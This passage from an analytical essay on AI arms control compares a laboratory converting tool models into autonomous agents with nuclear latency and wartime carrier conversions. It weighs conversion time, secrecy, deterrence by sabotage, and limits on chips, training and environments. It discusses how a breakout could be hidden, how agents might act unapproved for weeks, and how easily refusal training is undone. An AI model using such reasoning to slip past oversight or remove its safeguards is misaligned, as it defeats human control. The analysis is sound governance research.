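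| *Taigei*, tender | *Ryūhō* | December 1941 to November 1942 | 11 months |

The dates for *Zuihō* and *Shōhō* come from *The Japanese Developments* (MacDonald, 1962), part of a history in the US Navy's aviation magazine. The liners' times run from the navy's purchase of the ships and include work that any unfinished liner would have needed.

*Taigei* was designed for quick conversion, and the navy had planned to convert it in three months. The work took nearly four times as long, and enemy action caused only part of the delay. The ship's builders had little experience of welding, and its hull was weak. The diesel engines had produced only half the expected power, so engineers replaced them with steam turbines. American bombers then hit the ship in the shipyard in April 1942, which delayed the work further (MacDonald, 1963, *The End of the 'Bokubokan' in WW II*).

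Japan had given two years' notice and had been free of the treaty limits for three years when work on *Takasaki* began, so these conversions weren't a breakout from a treaty in force. They are a precedent only for the preparation, much of which took place under the treaties.

Anyone could see the ships, so Japan's secrecy concerned their purpose and the conversion itself. According to Navypedia, an online reference work on warships, the navy converted *Taigei* under a confidential mobilisation plan. To keep the conversion of the two liners secret, the navy called them No. 1001 Ship and No. 1002 Ship during the work. *Japanese Naval Shipbuilding*, a 1945 US Navy bulletin, notes that Japan never announced the conversion of *Ryūhō*, *Chitose* or *Chiyoda*. Japan also lied about the size of carriers it had built openly. MacDonald reports that the official figure for both *Sōryū* and *Hiryū* was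 10,050 tons, but they displaced about 18,000 and 18,500.

The secrecy seems to have had some effect. The American manual that gives *Taigei*'s speed and guns still listed it as a tender in June 1943, six months after it had become a carrier. Two months later, the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Japanese Aircraft Carriers* (1943) mentioned reports that Japan had converted tenders, passenger ships and oilers, but described the appearance of only a few. However, a printed manual may lag behind what analysts know, and because the two countries were at war, American inspectors could not board the ship as they could have in peacetime.

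If a rival's only response was to build new carriers, Japan hardly needed to hide its conversions. The large carrier *Shōkaku* took 44 months to build, while converting *Takasaki* took about a year. But a rival could also have converted ships, as the United States did with cruiser hulls during the war, which would have shortened R considerably. Secrecy was probably more useful earlier, because a government that understood in 1935 what the tenders were for could have started building years before the first conversion. The inequality doesn't account for this because it measures time only from the decision.

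The carriers also had to be useful once finished, and MacDonald calls the results of Japan's quick conversions discouraging. After losing four carriers at Midway in 1942, the navy gave the battleships *Ise* and *Hyūga* short flight decks. By the time they fought at Leyte Gulf in 1944, Japan had no aircraft for them, so they served as ordinary battleships. In the terms of the inequality, C had ended but P never would. Martin Stansfeld, in a book on what he calls Japan's shadow fleet, treats the conversions as a secret attempt to match the United States in carriers. He argues that the slower converted ships took up launch facilities that Japan could have used to build fast carriers.

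### Weapons that software can make autonomous

The same aircraft can serve as a remotely controlled drone or an autonomous one. A remote operator watches the video, chooses a target and orders the attack. If the drone's software can already recognise and follow targets, an engineer may be able to make it autonomous by removing the step where it waits for the order. Some warships' missile defences already let the crew approve each shot or switch to an automatic mode when missiles arrive too fast for people to react.

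The owner of such a drone could convert it to autonomous operation in minutes and benefit in the first battle, before any government could detect the change and respond. An inspector who had examined the drone the day before would have found a legal weapon, because its owner needed to hide only the software.

To address this problem, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that states should be able to prove after each attack that a person had ordered it, rather than show in advance that a weapon could not act alone. A state would record what the operator saw and did, and who was accountable. It would keep the record but give a treaty organisation a hash, a short code calculated from the record. The organisation could later ask to see the records of particular attacks. If anyone had altered a record, it would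 no longer match its hash.

Under this check, a cheat would have to hide more than its software, because an autonomous attack would leave either no record of an operator's order or a false one made in advance. However, the check takes place after the attack. It can deter a state that expects to fight for months and answer for its conduct, but it offers little protection against a single surprise strike that decides a war.

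Later writers focused on whether states would keep the operator in place under pressure. Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that remote control adds delay, so a military that expects to face faster, autonomous opponents has a reason to remove the operator. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, doubted that states would trust each other to keep a ban they couldn't verify. Jamming in the war in Ukraine has since added another reason to remove the operator, because it cuts the link between drone and operator. Both sides have used drones that can finish an attack without that link. Jamming also makes it harder to record an operator's decision.

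Autonomous weapons are therefore the clearest case in which open preparation makes concealment almost unnecessary, because the conversion time (C) and the payoff time (P) are both tiny. An AI laboratory that lifts a few limits might match the conversion time, but it would match the payoff time only if its agents could do something decisive within hours. If they need a month, they will take thousands of actions that no person approved, and someone could notice any of them.

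### What is still worth hiding

Even a party planning an open breakout would have reasons to keep its decision date secret. In the first example, with a 30-day payoff and a 60-day response, the dash succeeded by 27 days. If a spy learned of the decision 30 days in advance, D would be −30, the response would take effect on day 30, and the dash would fail by 5 days. The laboratory would lose more time from such a leak than it could gain by cutting conversion from weeks to days.

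General intent is harder to hide and may not always be worth hiding. Levite and Dalton note that leaders sometimes conceal or lie about their nuclear aims, either to bargain more effectively or to calm opponents at home. Leaders may also disagree among themselves or change their minds, so there may be no settled intention for a spy to find. Levite and Dalton suggest judging intent from outside by asking whether the scale and order of each activity suit its stated purpose, and whether separate activities together fit a known route to a weapon. A laboratory with ten times as many four-hour environments as its safety tests could use would raise suspicion on both counts.

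Open preparation can also give other governments time to prepare. If they saw the stockpile and drew up plans that cut their response from 60 days to 14, the dash would finish 19 days after the response instead of 27 days before it. The laboratory would have avoided the work of hiding its components but lost 46 days in which to finish. Whether other governments would react this way depends on politics as well as timing.

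A written conversion plan is easier to conceal than a data centre, but secrecy makes it less useful. Someone has to decide in advance which customers lose their chips, which engineers drop their other work and who starts the first run. If only five people have read the plan, everyone else will spend the first day or two finding out what to do. Sharing it with five hundred would reduce that delay but make a leak more likely. Because the plan is strong evidence of hedging, a leak could bring inspectors and sanctions even if the director never intended to use it.

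Rehearsals present a similar choice. A full rehearsal would produce a working autonomous agent, even if only briefly, and so would breach a strict commitment before the breakout had begun. Without one, the director has only an estimate of C. If a five-day conversion overran by the same proportion as *Taigei*'s, it would take 19 days. With a 60-day response, the dash would still succeed with 13 days to spare, so a secret rehearsal would have been a needless risk. With a 40-day response, the overrun would make the dash finish 7 days too late instead of 7 days early. A laboratory could legally rehearse part of the process, such as testing how its model performs on long tasks, but it would learn less about the rest.

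When the payoff is slow, the agents are the hardest thing to hide. If the payoff takes 90 days and a response takes 60, the agents have to remain unnoticed until after day 35, which means a month of work after a five-day conversion. That may be possible if they do research inside one laboratory and only a few people see the results. It is much less likely if they have to deal with outsiders, as some advantages require. For example, a government that wanted agents to run its factories and offices would need years, and millions of people would work alongside them.

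## What stopping short gains, and how rivals respond

A party that could have agents within days may benefit from that ability without ever using it. Other governments, knowing this, may offer concessions or drop threats to keep it from going further, or they may attack it. Nuclear history has examples of both responses.

### Reasons to stay at the threshold

Levite and Dalton draw seven rationales for stopping short from past nuclear programmes. A threshold position is flexible, because a leader can move forward or back from it fairly quickly. It is formally legitimate, since no treaty forbids it. It can reassure both people at home who want the bomb and foreigners who fear it. It also gives the state something to trade. Sweden explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s and gained American cooperation on civil nuclear energy and a tacit promise of protection as a result.

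The other three rationales concern enemies. A threshold state can threaten to build the bomb if someone corners or attacks it. It can make the same threat to discourage a rival's nuclear programme, as Saudi leaders have done towards Iran. It can also use the threat to deter retaliation for smaller acts of aggression.

A government bound to tool-only AI could try most of these. For instance, it might offer to delete its four-hour training environments in return for a supply of better chips.

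Staying at the threshold also has drawbacks. Equipment and skills deteriorate unless the state keeps paying for them, technical staff may push to build a weapon, and other states may mistake a pause for a rush to build one. Levite and Dalton note that many states considered nuclear weapons between the 1960s and the 1980s, but relatively few tried to reach the threshold and stay there. Several accepted security guarantees instead.

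### How an unbuilt weapon might deter

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann, 2024) explains how a state could deter others with a nuclear weapon it doesn't have. According to Fuhrmann, any deterrent threat has three requirements: the defender must be able to hurt the challenger, there must be some chance that it would, and the challenger must believe that it will escape punishment if it holds back. A state without a bomb can try to meet these requirements with any of the threats below. The last column applies these threats to AI, which Fuhrmann's chapter does not discuss.

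| Means of deterrence | Threat | Nuclear example | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | To build the weapon | In 1961 Egypt's president, Nasser, promised to get atomic weapons if Israel built them | To build agents if a rival does |
| Delayed attack | To build the weapon and then use it | China or North Korea might fear that Japan would make a bomb during a long crisis | To build agents and turn them on an attacker's computers |
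| Doubt | To use a weapon the state may already have | In 1991 the American commander in the Gulf feared that Iraq had a nuclear device | To use agents that may already be running in secret |

A threat to build the weapon is the easiest to believe, but it hurts the challenger least. Using the weapon would hurt the challenger far more, but that threat is harder to believe because the user would also suffer terribly.

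Each approach faces the same three obstacles. The first is that punishment comes late, so a challenger may not foresee it, may expect to win before it arrives, or may care little because it will fall on a successor. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in 1939 in little more than a month, too fast for almost any state to build a bomb. The second is that breakout also harms the state that threatens it, since it invites sanctions and a state can break out only once. The third is that the threat may provoke the attack or arms race it was supposed to prevent.

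Fuhrmann proposes a remedy for each obstacle, though they overlap. Known plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium shorten the delay. They also show that a state is serious, because they are expensive and attract foreign pressure. In the early 1980s Belgium could probably have built a bomb about as quickly as Argentina, but only Argentina had an active programme to make fissile material and worried other governments.

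When the stakes are high, it is easier to believe that a state would accept the consequences of breakout. Nobody expected Japan to respond by building a bomb when Russian aircraft briefly entered its airspace in 2006. But during the Falklands war of 1982, American officials thought a humiliating defeat would virtually guarantee that Argentina developed a nuclear capability.

A state can remedy instability through restraint, by accepting inspections and avoiding work that is useful only for weapons, so that others believe it will stay non-nuclear if they leave it alone. That belief makes the threat to build a bomb more effective, because a challenger who expects the bomb anyway has no reason to hold back. But restraint weakens deterrence by doubt, since a state can't convincingly promise that it has no weapon while hinting that it might have one.

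An AI laboratory that was days away from having autonomous agents would have solved much of the problem of delay. Restraint would be harder, because almost everything the laboratory owns is useful for both tools and agents, so it has little agent-only work to give up.

### Why bargaining power may peak early

In *Atomic Leverage*, the political scientist Tristan Volpe (2017) argues that states face a dilemma when they use their nuclear potential to demand something new, such as aid or territory. A state far from the bomb can't make a frightening threat. As it gets closer, its threat becomes more credible but its promise to stop becomes less so, and it must accept more burdensome limits to be believed. Bargaining power therefore peaks at a "sweet spot" between too little capability and too much. In the cases he examined, states reached this point when they became able to produce fissile material.

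*Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe's (2015) doctoral dissertation, traces the pattern through Japan, North Korea and Iran. In the 1960s Japan used its nuclear prospects to press the United States to return Okinawa. North Korea was willing to promise restraint in 1994, when its capability was still low, but in 2007 it was reluctant to disable a much more advanced programme. Iran's case showed that an advanced state can still reassure others, but that it must give up a lot at the start for modest rewards. According to the publisher's description of *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe, 2023), some states won concessions from superpowers with this strategy, but it failed for many others.

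Fuhrmann disagrees in part. He expects states closer to a bomb to have more influence in general, and thinks they can still signal restraint by joining treaties and avoiding weapons-only work. He and Volpe differ partly because Volpe studies demands for change, while Fuhrmann mainly studies attempts to prevent it. A party deterring an attack wants to be able to punish quickly, whereas one seeking a deal needs something to give up and a way to prove that it has done so.

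If Volpe is right, an AI laboratory that could build autonomous agents within a week is too close to them to bargain well. It might have got better terms when it still needed six months, because its rivals would then have had months of warning if it broke a promise to stop.

### What the statistics show

In a talk about *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) described a database of about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries, from small laboratories to commercial plants. He used it to study pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010, measuring how similarly the two states in each pair voted at the United Nations, a standard proxy for agreement on foreign policy. He then examined what happened after one of them gained the ability to make fissile material.

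States that build such plants may differ from other states in many ways, so a simple comparison would mislead. Fuhrmann used matching and weighting to find comparable pairs of states, then applied difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in voting agreement after a state gained the capability with the change over the same period in pairs where neither state did. If, for example, agreement rose by ten points in the first group and four in the second, the estimated effect would be six points.

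When the newly capable state was not racing for a bomb, the rivals' foreign policies became 8% to 12% more similar, an effect that lasted at least six years. When it was racing, they became 10% to 32% less similar. States with restrained programmes also had fewer international crises and were able to deter rivals from building nuclear weapons. American allies with restrained programmes eventually got more American troops on their soil. States with unrestrained programmes deterred conflict much less reliably and faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

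These results fit the theory, but votes at the United Nations differ greatly from decisions about war. Fuhrmann also had to classify programmes by what the state was doing, whereas deterrence depends on what its rivals believe. Israeli officials, for instance, have disagreed about Iran's intentions. For this reason, he came to regard the statistics as secondary to his case studies.

Mehta and Whitlark (2017) were more pessimistic in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*. They concluded from data on latency and on military and bargaining outcomes that "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence". They predicted that latency would harm Iran's economy and security more than it would help them.

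Fuhrmann's results suggest one way to reconcile the two studies. If restrained programmes help a state and unrestrained ones harm it, an average over both could show little benefit. Mehta and Whitlark's warning would then apply most strongly to a state that can't convince others of its restraint. A tool-only party with a week-long conversion time could easily be in that position.

### The record of preventive attacks

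In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons between 1942 and 2007. Most took place during ongoing wars. Allied bombers hit a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway after a British commando raid on it had failed, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Israel attacked an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 without warning.

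Governments have considered many more attacks than they have carried out. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered a preventive attack on nuclear plants. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. The United States considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994.

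Fuhrmann finds that attacks on nuclear programs are more likely when the two states have fought before and when the target is authoritarian. They are less likely when the target has many facilities or could retaliate painfully. Following the rules gives limited protection, as Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor that was officially civilian and under international safeguards.

Iran had several sites, one of them deep under a mountain, and was still attacked in June 2025 and again from February 2026. Levite and Dalton point out that Israel held back for years while Iran was at the threshold. Israel struck after apparently concluding that Iran was moving past the threshold, although American intelligence assessed in 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb.

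Governments could draw opposite lessons from Iran's experience. Iran's leaders might decide that they should have built the bomb, since North Korea did and has fared better than Iraq, Libya or Ukraine. Other governments might decide that Iran's mistake was getting so close to a bomb, and stay further from the threshold.

One case can't show which lesson is right, because nobody knows how Israel would have treated an Iran with a bomb or one without uranium enriched to 60%. Israel's long delay does suggest that its beliefs about Iran's next step mattered more than Iran's capability. This would worry a tool-only party, because rivals who think it can convert in five days may feel they have to attack on suspicion, since proof would come too late.

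### Schelling's race to rearm

The economist Thomas Schelling examined a similar problem in his 1962 article *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*. He pointed out that countries that destroyed all their weapons would still know how to make them, so a crisis could set off a race to rearm. The stability of a disarmed world would depend on whether a modest head start could decide that race, because if it could, each side would have a reason to start first. In a passage that Fuhrmann quotes, Schelling warned that a country might even go to war with whatever it had to stop an opponent from rearming first.

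Later writers disagreed about how such a race would go. Jonathan Schell proposed in 1984 that nuclear powers should dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. He assumed that the second side to rearm could still retaliate, and thought leaders would see that aggression still ended in annihilation, like chess players who stop a game four moves before checkmate instead of two. Kenneth Waltz, who thought nuclear weapons kept the peace, expected states to hurry to rearm for fear that a rival would do so first and act before they could retaliate.

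Two AI powers, A and B, face the same question. Both are bound to build only tools and are days from having agents. Each can either convert now or wait and convert only after seeing the other do so. The table gives each outcome an illustrative value from 0 to 10.

| Choices | If a head start does not decide the race | If a head start decides the race |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | A 6, B 6 | A 6, B 6 |
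| A converts, B waits | A 4, B 1 | A 9, B 0 |
| A waits, B converts | A 1, B 4 | A 0, B 9 |
| Both convert now | A 2, B 2 | A 2, B 2 |

Suppose a head start does not decide the race. A then does better by matching B's choice. If B waits, A gets 6 by waiting and 4 by converting. If B converts, A gets 2 by converting at once and 1 by waiting. Either both sides waiting or both converting can therefore last, and A's choice depends on how far it trusts B to wait. With these values, A should wait if it thinks the chance that B will wait is more than one in three.

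If a head start decides the race, A does better by converting whatever B does. A gets 9 instead of 6 if B doesn't convert, and 2 instead of 0 if B does. B has the same incentive, so both convert and get 2 each, though both would have preferred the 6 they had before.

Neither power would know in advance which column it was in. Let q be the probability that a head start is decisive. Converting while B waits is then worth 4 + 5q to A on average, which exceeds the 6 it gets if both wait when q is above 40%. Above that threshold, A should convert even if it is certain B would wait. At 20%, A should wait only if it thinks B is at least 55% likely to do the same.

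The size of the head start depends on how long each side takes to convert:

A's head start = time B takes to notice + B's conversion time − A's conversion time

If A and B each need 5 days to convert, and B notices and starts 2 days after A, A's agents run for 2 days before B's begin. If B needs 60 days to convert, A's head start is 57 days. Whether a head start is decisive depends on what the agents can do during it. Suppose they improve their own successors, so that their abilities double every 30 days. A 2-day head start then makes A's agents about 5% more capable than B's, and a 57-day head start makes them nearly four times as capable. If abilities doubled every day, even a 2-day head start would make A's agents four times as capable.

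Mutual readiness can therefore deter when both sides convert at similar speeds, notice each other's moves quickly, and would need weeks or months of agent work to gain a decisive advantage. It rewards moving first when agents could gain that advantage in days, when one side converts much more slowly, or when a conversion could stay secret for weeks.

Both sides being ready has no special advantage here over both being slow. If both needed 60 days to convert, A's head start would still be only 2 days, and B would have almost two months to protest, impose sanctions or sabotage the work. The reason to be ready is that the other side might be, and a government that gave up its stock of components unilaterally would risk facing a head start of 57 days instead of 2.

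### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that can't catch up could instead try to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that governments already have this option. The paper calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. No state would make the attempt, because each would expect this response.

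In the payoff table, sabotage makes a decisive head start less attractive. Suppose B can wreck A's project with probability s, and that A then gets 0 instead of 9. Converting alone is worth an average of 9 × (1 − s) to A. If s is more than one in three, that is less than the 6 A gets from waiting. Sabotage could therefore deter A even if it failed more often than it worked. But B would have to succeed before A's agents produced their advantage, perhaps within days of A's decision to convert.

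Critics doubt that rivals could see enough to act at the right time. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. They might miss a real breakthrough, or they might attack because of a false alarm. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, questions the comparison with mutual assured destruction, since a saboteur has to act beforehand on uncertain evidence, whereas a nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack.

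Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated some of these difficulties. They suggest that governments tell each other which acts would provoke which responses, place data centres far from cities, and consider inspections to reduce false alarms. These measures would help most against a large project that takes months. If a rival already had all the components and needed a week to finish, a saboteur would have to be in position beforehand, and would be tempted to attack while the rival was still keeping its promise.

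Governments hesitate to bomb working reactors because they could spread radioactive material over a wide area. Bombing a data centre carries no such danger, so it might seem more acceptable. But the attack would destroy chips without affecting any copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

States build enrichment plants on purpose, and other governments notice because the plants are rare and expensive. AI companies reach the threshold by selling products that work. Their coding assistants, graders and data centres cost billions, but the companies would have paid for them anyway, so the spending is weak evidence that they want to build agents in breach of a commitment. It therefore doesn't provide the costly signal that Fuhrmann's first remedy depends on.

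A company also can't make the threats and promises that deterrence depends on. Its government might not know how quickly it could convert, and its directors might not want it to serve as a deterrent. A rival government could easily mistake the company's latency for a national strategy. If the rival responded by stockpiling components itself, the company's government would have a real reason to start hedging.

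Readiness is also hard to display. Fuhrmann recounted in his talk that, before North Korea's first nuclear test, its officials showed a visiting American scientist a glass jar of plutonium metal and told his group that they had now seen the country's deterrent. An AI laboratory has no equivalent to show, because visitors could look at its chips and training environments without learning whether conversion would take three days or three months. A working agent would be convincing, but a strict commitment forbids building one. A government might therefore exaggerate its readiness, or be much more ready than its rivals realise.

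Disproving readiness is even harder. A state can hand over its uranium and let inspectors dismantle its centrifuges, but a laboratory that deletes a model's weights in front of inspectors can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere. All the leading laboratories had working agents before any commitment began, so their rivals would have good reason to wonder whether copies remained. Every party would practise deterrence by doubt whether it wanted to or not, and Fuhrmann considers this the form of deterrence most likely to provoke an attack.

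AI breakout is also easier to reverse than nuclear breakout. Only South Africa has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all, so a threat to build them is a threat to do something nearly permanent. A government could run agents for a month, switch them off and say that it had returned to compliance. Its threat to convert is more believable because carrying it out would commit the government to less. But rivals could also rely less on its promise to stop, since it could start again the following week.

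## Lengthening conversion time by limiting components

If two AI powers each need months rather than days to convert their tools into autonomous agents, neither is more exposed to the other, and other governments have more time to react. A treaty could therefore restrict the components of an agent as well as the agent itself. American officials considered a plan of this kind for nuclear energy in 1946, when no other country had the bomb.

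### Warning time in the 1946 plan

The plan came from five consultants to the State Department, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) argued that inspection alone could not restrain competing national programmes. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine, enrichment plant and plutonium-producing reactor. Countries and companies could still do safer work, such as using radioactive tracers in research, running small research reactors, and generating power from fuel that was hard to turn into bombs.

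An activity counted as dangerous if it solved the problem of obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235, or making them into a weapon. Uranium mining counted, even though it is an early step in making a bomb. Because only the Authority could mine, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they wanted the uranium for. Barnard and colleagues thought it a great advantage that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

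The plan, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, relied on delay because the Authority could not have defended a plant against the country around it. The Authority would distribute its plants among countries, so a government that seized those on its own soil would leave its rivals with similar plants. It would also keep stockpiles small and, where practicable, in forms unsuitable for bombs. A seizure would raise the alarm at once, and the country responsible would still need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war. Barnard and colleagues thought a country that took the fuel from one of the safer power stations might need two or three years to make even a few weapons.

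The United States put a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

An equivalent for AI might give an international body sole ownership of long-task environments. Laboratories would send it their models for safety tests, so they would have no legitimate reason to keep their own four-hour environments, and possession alone would be a violation. The warning would be less dependable than with reactors, because troops seizing a reactor are easy to notice, while an employee could copy the environments and leave the originals in place.

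### A breakout target for AI

The forum post from September 2026 that recommends a breakout time of two to three years proposes building a similar delay into a pause on AI development. Regulators would ask how long a skilled, well-resourced team would need to get from the best permitted system to one that could improve itself or help with a biological attack. The author rejects both freezing AI at its current level and banning only systems that are already dangerous.

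The target conversion time is long because AI helps to build better AI, so progress speeds up. The last fifth of the distance to a dangerous system may take less time than the fifth before it, which makes forecasts unreliable. The author wants at least one year in practice, because governments and international organisations react slowly, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months.

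Regulators could meet the target by limiting models, chips or both. In the author's example, permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give about the same breakout time as permitting an older model, Anthropic's Fable 5.0, with twice as many. The author thinks self-improving AI is one or two years away at the current pace, so a freeze would already miss the target. The author therefore suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models.

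Regulators could also tighten the limits later. If someone leaked a training method 20% more efficient, regulators might order the best permitted model destroyed and fall back to the one before it. If someone publicly released a model above the limit, regulators would reduce the number of chips anyone could hold.

Autonomous agents are a different target because they already exist. A laboratory with a strong tool model doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to make an agent. Replacing the model with a weaker one may therefore barely lengthen conversion, since the laboratory would follow the same steps to make a weaker agent. The main effect would be a longer payoff time, because weaker agents take longer to achieve anything decisive, and this could be enough to defeat a breakout. In the earlier example of a 5-day conversion, a 30-day payoff and a response on day 62, the breakout succeeded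 with 27 days to spare. If a weaker model doubled the payoff time, the breakout would fail by 3 days.

To stop agents from running at all, the other governments in that example would need conversion to take longer than 62 days. Three months would give them four weeks to spare, so a tool-only treaty may not need a margin of years. But a laboratory will take the fastest route available:

conversion time = the shortest time among the routes still open

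A limit that adds a year to retraining achieves nothing if the laboratory still has an old agent on a disk.

### Chips and training compute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute now calls itself, has published a detailed set of limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty against AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. The United States and China would lead it. The main thresholds count arithmetic operations, or measure computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

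- No one may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model.
- No one may use more than 10²³ operations for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty.
- Any training run above 10²² operations needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.

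Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could do only a limited amount of computation. The thresholds are much less effective against an open breakout, because a government that has decided to break the treaty can ignore them and take over the monitored chips. The speed of the breakout then depends partly on how many chips the government has.

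The table below extends the earlier worked example to laboratories with fewer chips. In that example, extra chips speed up only part of each training step.

| Chips | Whole conversion, tasks up to 20 minutes | Whole conversion, tasks up to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cluster | 12 days | 39 days |
| A quarter of it | 22 days | 89 days |
| A tenth of it | 41 days | 189 days |

Cutting a laboratory's chips to a tenth would lengthen a conversion from just under six weeks to about six months. It would also cut the laboratory's capacity to serve customers to roughly a tenth. The cap would have to include the chips that answer ordinary requests, because a laboratory that broke out would use those too. The cap would not delay a model that can already act, since it needs no training, but with fewer chips the laboratory would run fewer agents and take longer to benefit from them.

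Scher and colleagues considered going further by having governments scrap the existing chips and the supply chain that makes them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they concluded that the extra time was not clearly worth losing the chips' other uses. Their draft treaty still lets its governing council limit annual chip production, to prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing.

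A cheaper option is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections than answering questions, so a data centre with slow cables could serve tool users but not train large models. Engineers would have to rewire it before a conversion. The delay might be modest, however, because slow cables would hinder only part of the work. Reinforcement learning consists largely of practice attempts, which Cursor ran on separate clusters.

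### Post-training

The draft treaty's cap on post-training, 10²³ operations, would permit some conversions and rule out others. Together AI trained the coding agent DeepSWE in six days, using about 9,200 H100-hours. At half the chip's rated speed, that is 1.6 × 10²² operations, which would need approval but is well below the cap. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far more capable agent, had a reinforcement-learning budget of more than 10% of the cost of its original training. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, as Scher and colleagues report for DeepSeek-V3, the reinforcement learning took at least 3 × 10²³, or three times the cap.

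A party breaking out would ignore this cap as well, but the cap still matters because a model that has never practised long tasks would begin the breakout without that skill. Limiting the length of practice tasks would prevent such practice better than limiting the number of operations. If tool models could train only on tasks of up to ten minutes, then by the earlier estimates a laboratory would need three weeks to three months of retraining to get a dependable agent. Lifting the limits on a model that had already practised long tasks would take only one to four days.

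Such a rule would need to cover imitation of recorded agent work as well as reinforcement learning, since a model can learn from either. It would also need to cover short records that a developer has joined into long sessions, as the K2-Horizon team did.

The rule would be expensive because the leading models of late 2026 have already been trained on long tasks, and a treaty wouldn't undo that training. Developers would have to withdraw those models and rebuild their tools from versions saved before agent training began. For K2-Horizon, that means versions from before the models were trained to handle longer texts. The rebuilt assistants would probably lose track sooner on long tasks, partly because they would have had less training in summarising their own work.

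### Environments, old agents and research

Deleting long-task environments would affect tool users little, but a laboratory could rebuild the environments. The K2-Horizon team used 908 coding tasks of up to four hours. If an engineer with a coding assistant could build and check two such environments a day, fifty engineers could replace all 908 in about nine working days. Building 10,000 would take them 100 working days. Public collections would shorten this, and training could start before all the environments were ready. The laboratory would have to keep short-task environments and graders, because coding assistants depend on them too.

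Destroying the weights of old agents closes a breakout route that takes only hours. Tool users would lose nothing directly, since nobody could legally run those agents anyway. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, suggests that countries might have to delete any system able to automate AI research, because such a system could make breakout very fast even with few chips. It notes that verifying the deletion "appears difficult".

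Limits on research would do little to lengthen conversion time at the start of a treaty, but they could stop it from getting shorter later. Scher and colleagues would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as methods for training across scattered clusters and the design of better AI chips. Applied work such as medical diagnosis would continue. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so the group most affected would be fairly small.

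A tool-only treaty could ban only methods for training models on long tasks. Tools would keep improving, but some of the permitted work would also help agents. For example, a better way to train a model on five-minute tasks might also work on five-hour ones.

### Barriers inside the model

Developers could also try to make the tool model itself hard to convert into an agent. The 1946 planners proposed something similar for nuclear fuel, which they called denaturing. The Authority would mix the explosive material with another isotope of the same element, which ordinary chemistry cannot remove. In a Department of State (1946) press release archived with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, twelve scientists from the bomb project said they thought a country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country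 that already had a plant would need only some months. The scientists warned against counting on even one year without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed.

AI developers usually suppress an unwanted ability by training the finished model not to use it, but this is easy to reverse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that researchers have consistently undone such safeguards with several hundred steps of further training or fewer. One explanation it quotes is that late training usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. A tool model that had been trained on long tasks and then trained to refuse them would probably regain the ability quickly with further training.

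O'Brien and colleagues tried leaving knowledge out from the start, using biology related to weapons as a test case. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the initial training documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models knew much less of the unwanted biology and performed as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as models with the earlier safeguards could resist.

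That resistance represents little training time. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the 300 million tokens required about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 running at half its rated speed could do that in seven hours. The resistance might have lasted longer, but a laboratory planning a conversion could also do much more training. DeepSWE's training consisted of 102,400 attempts, which would exceed 300 million tokens if each attempt averaged 3,000 tokens.

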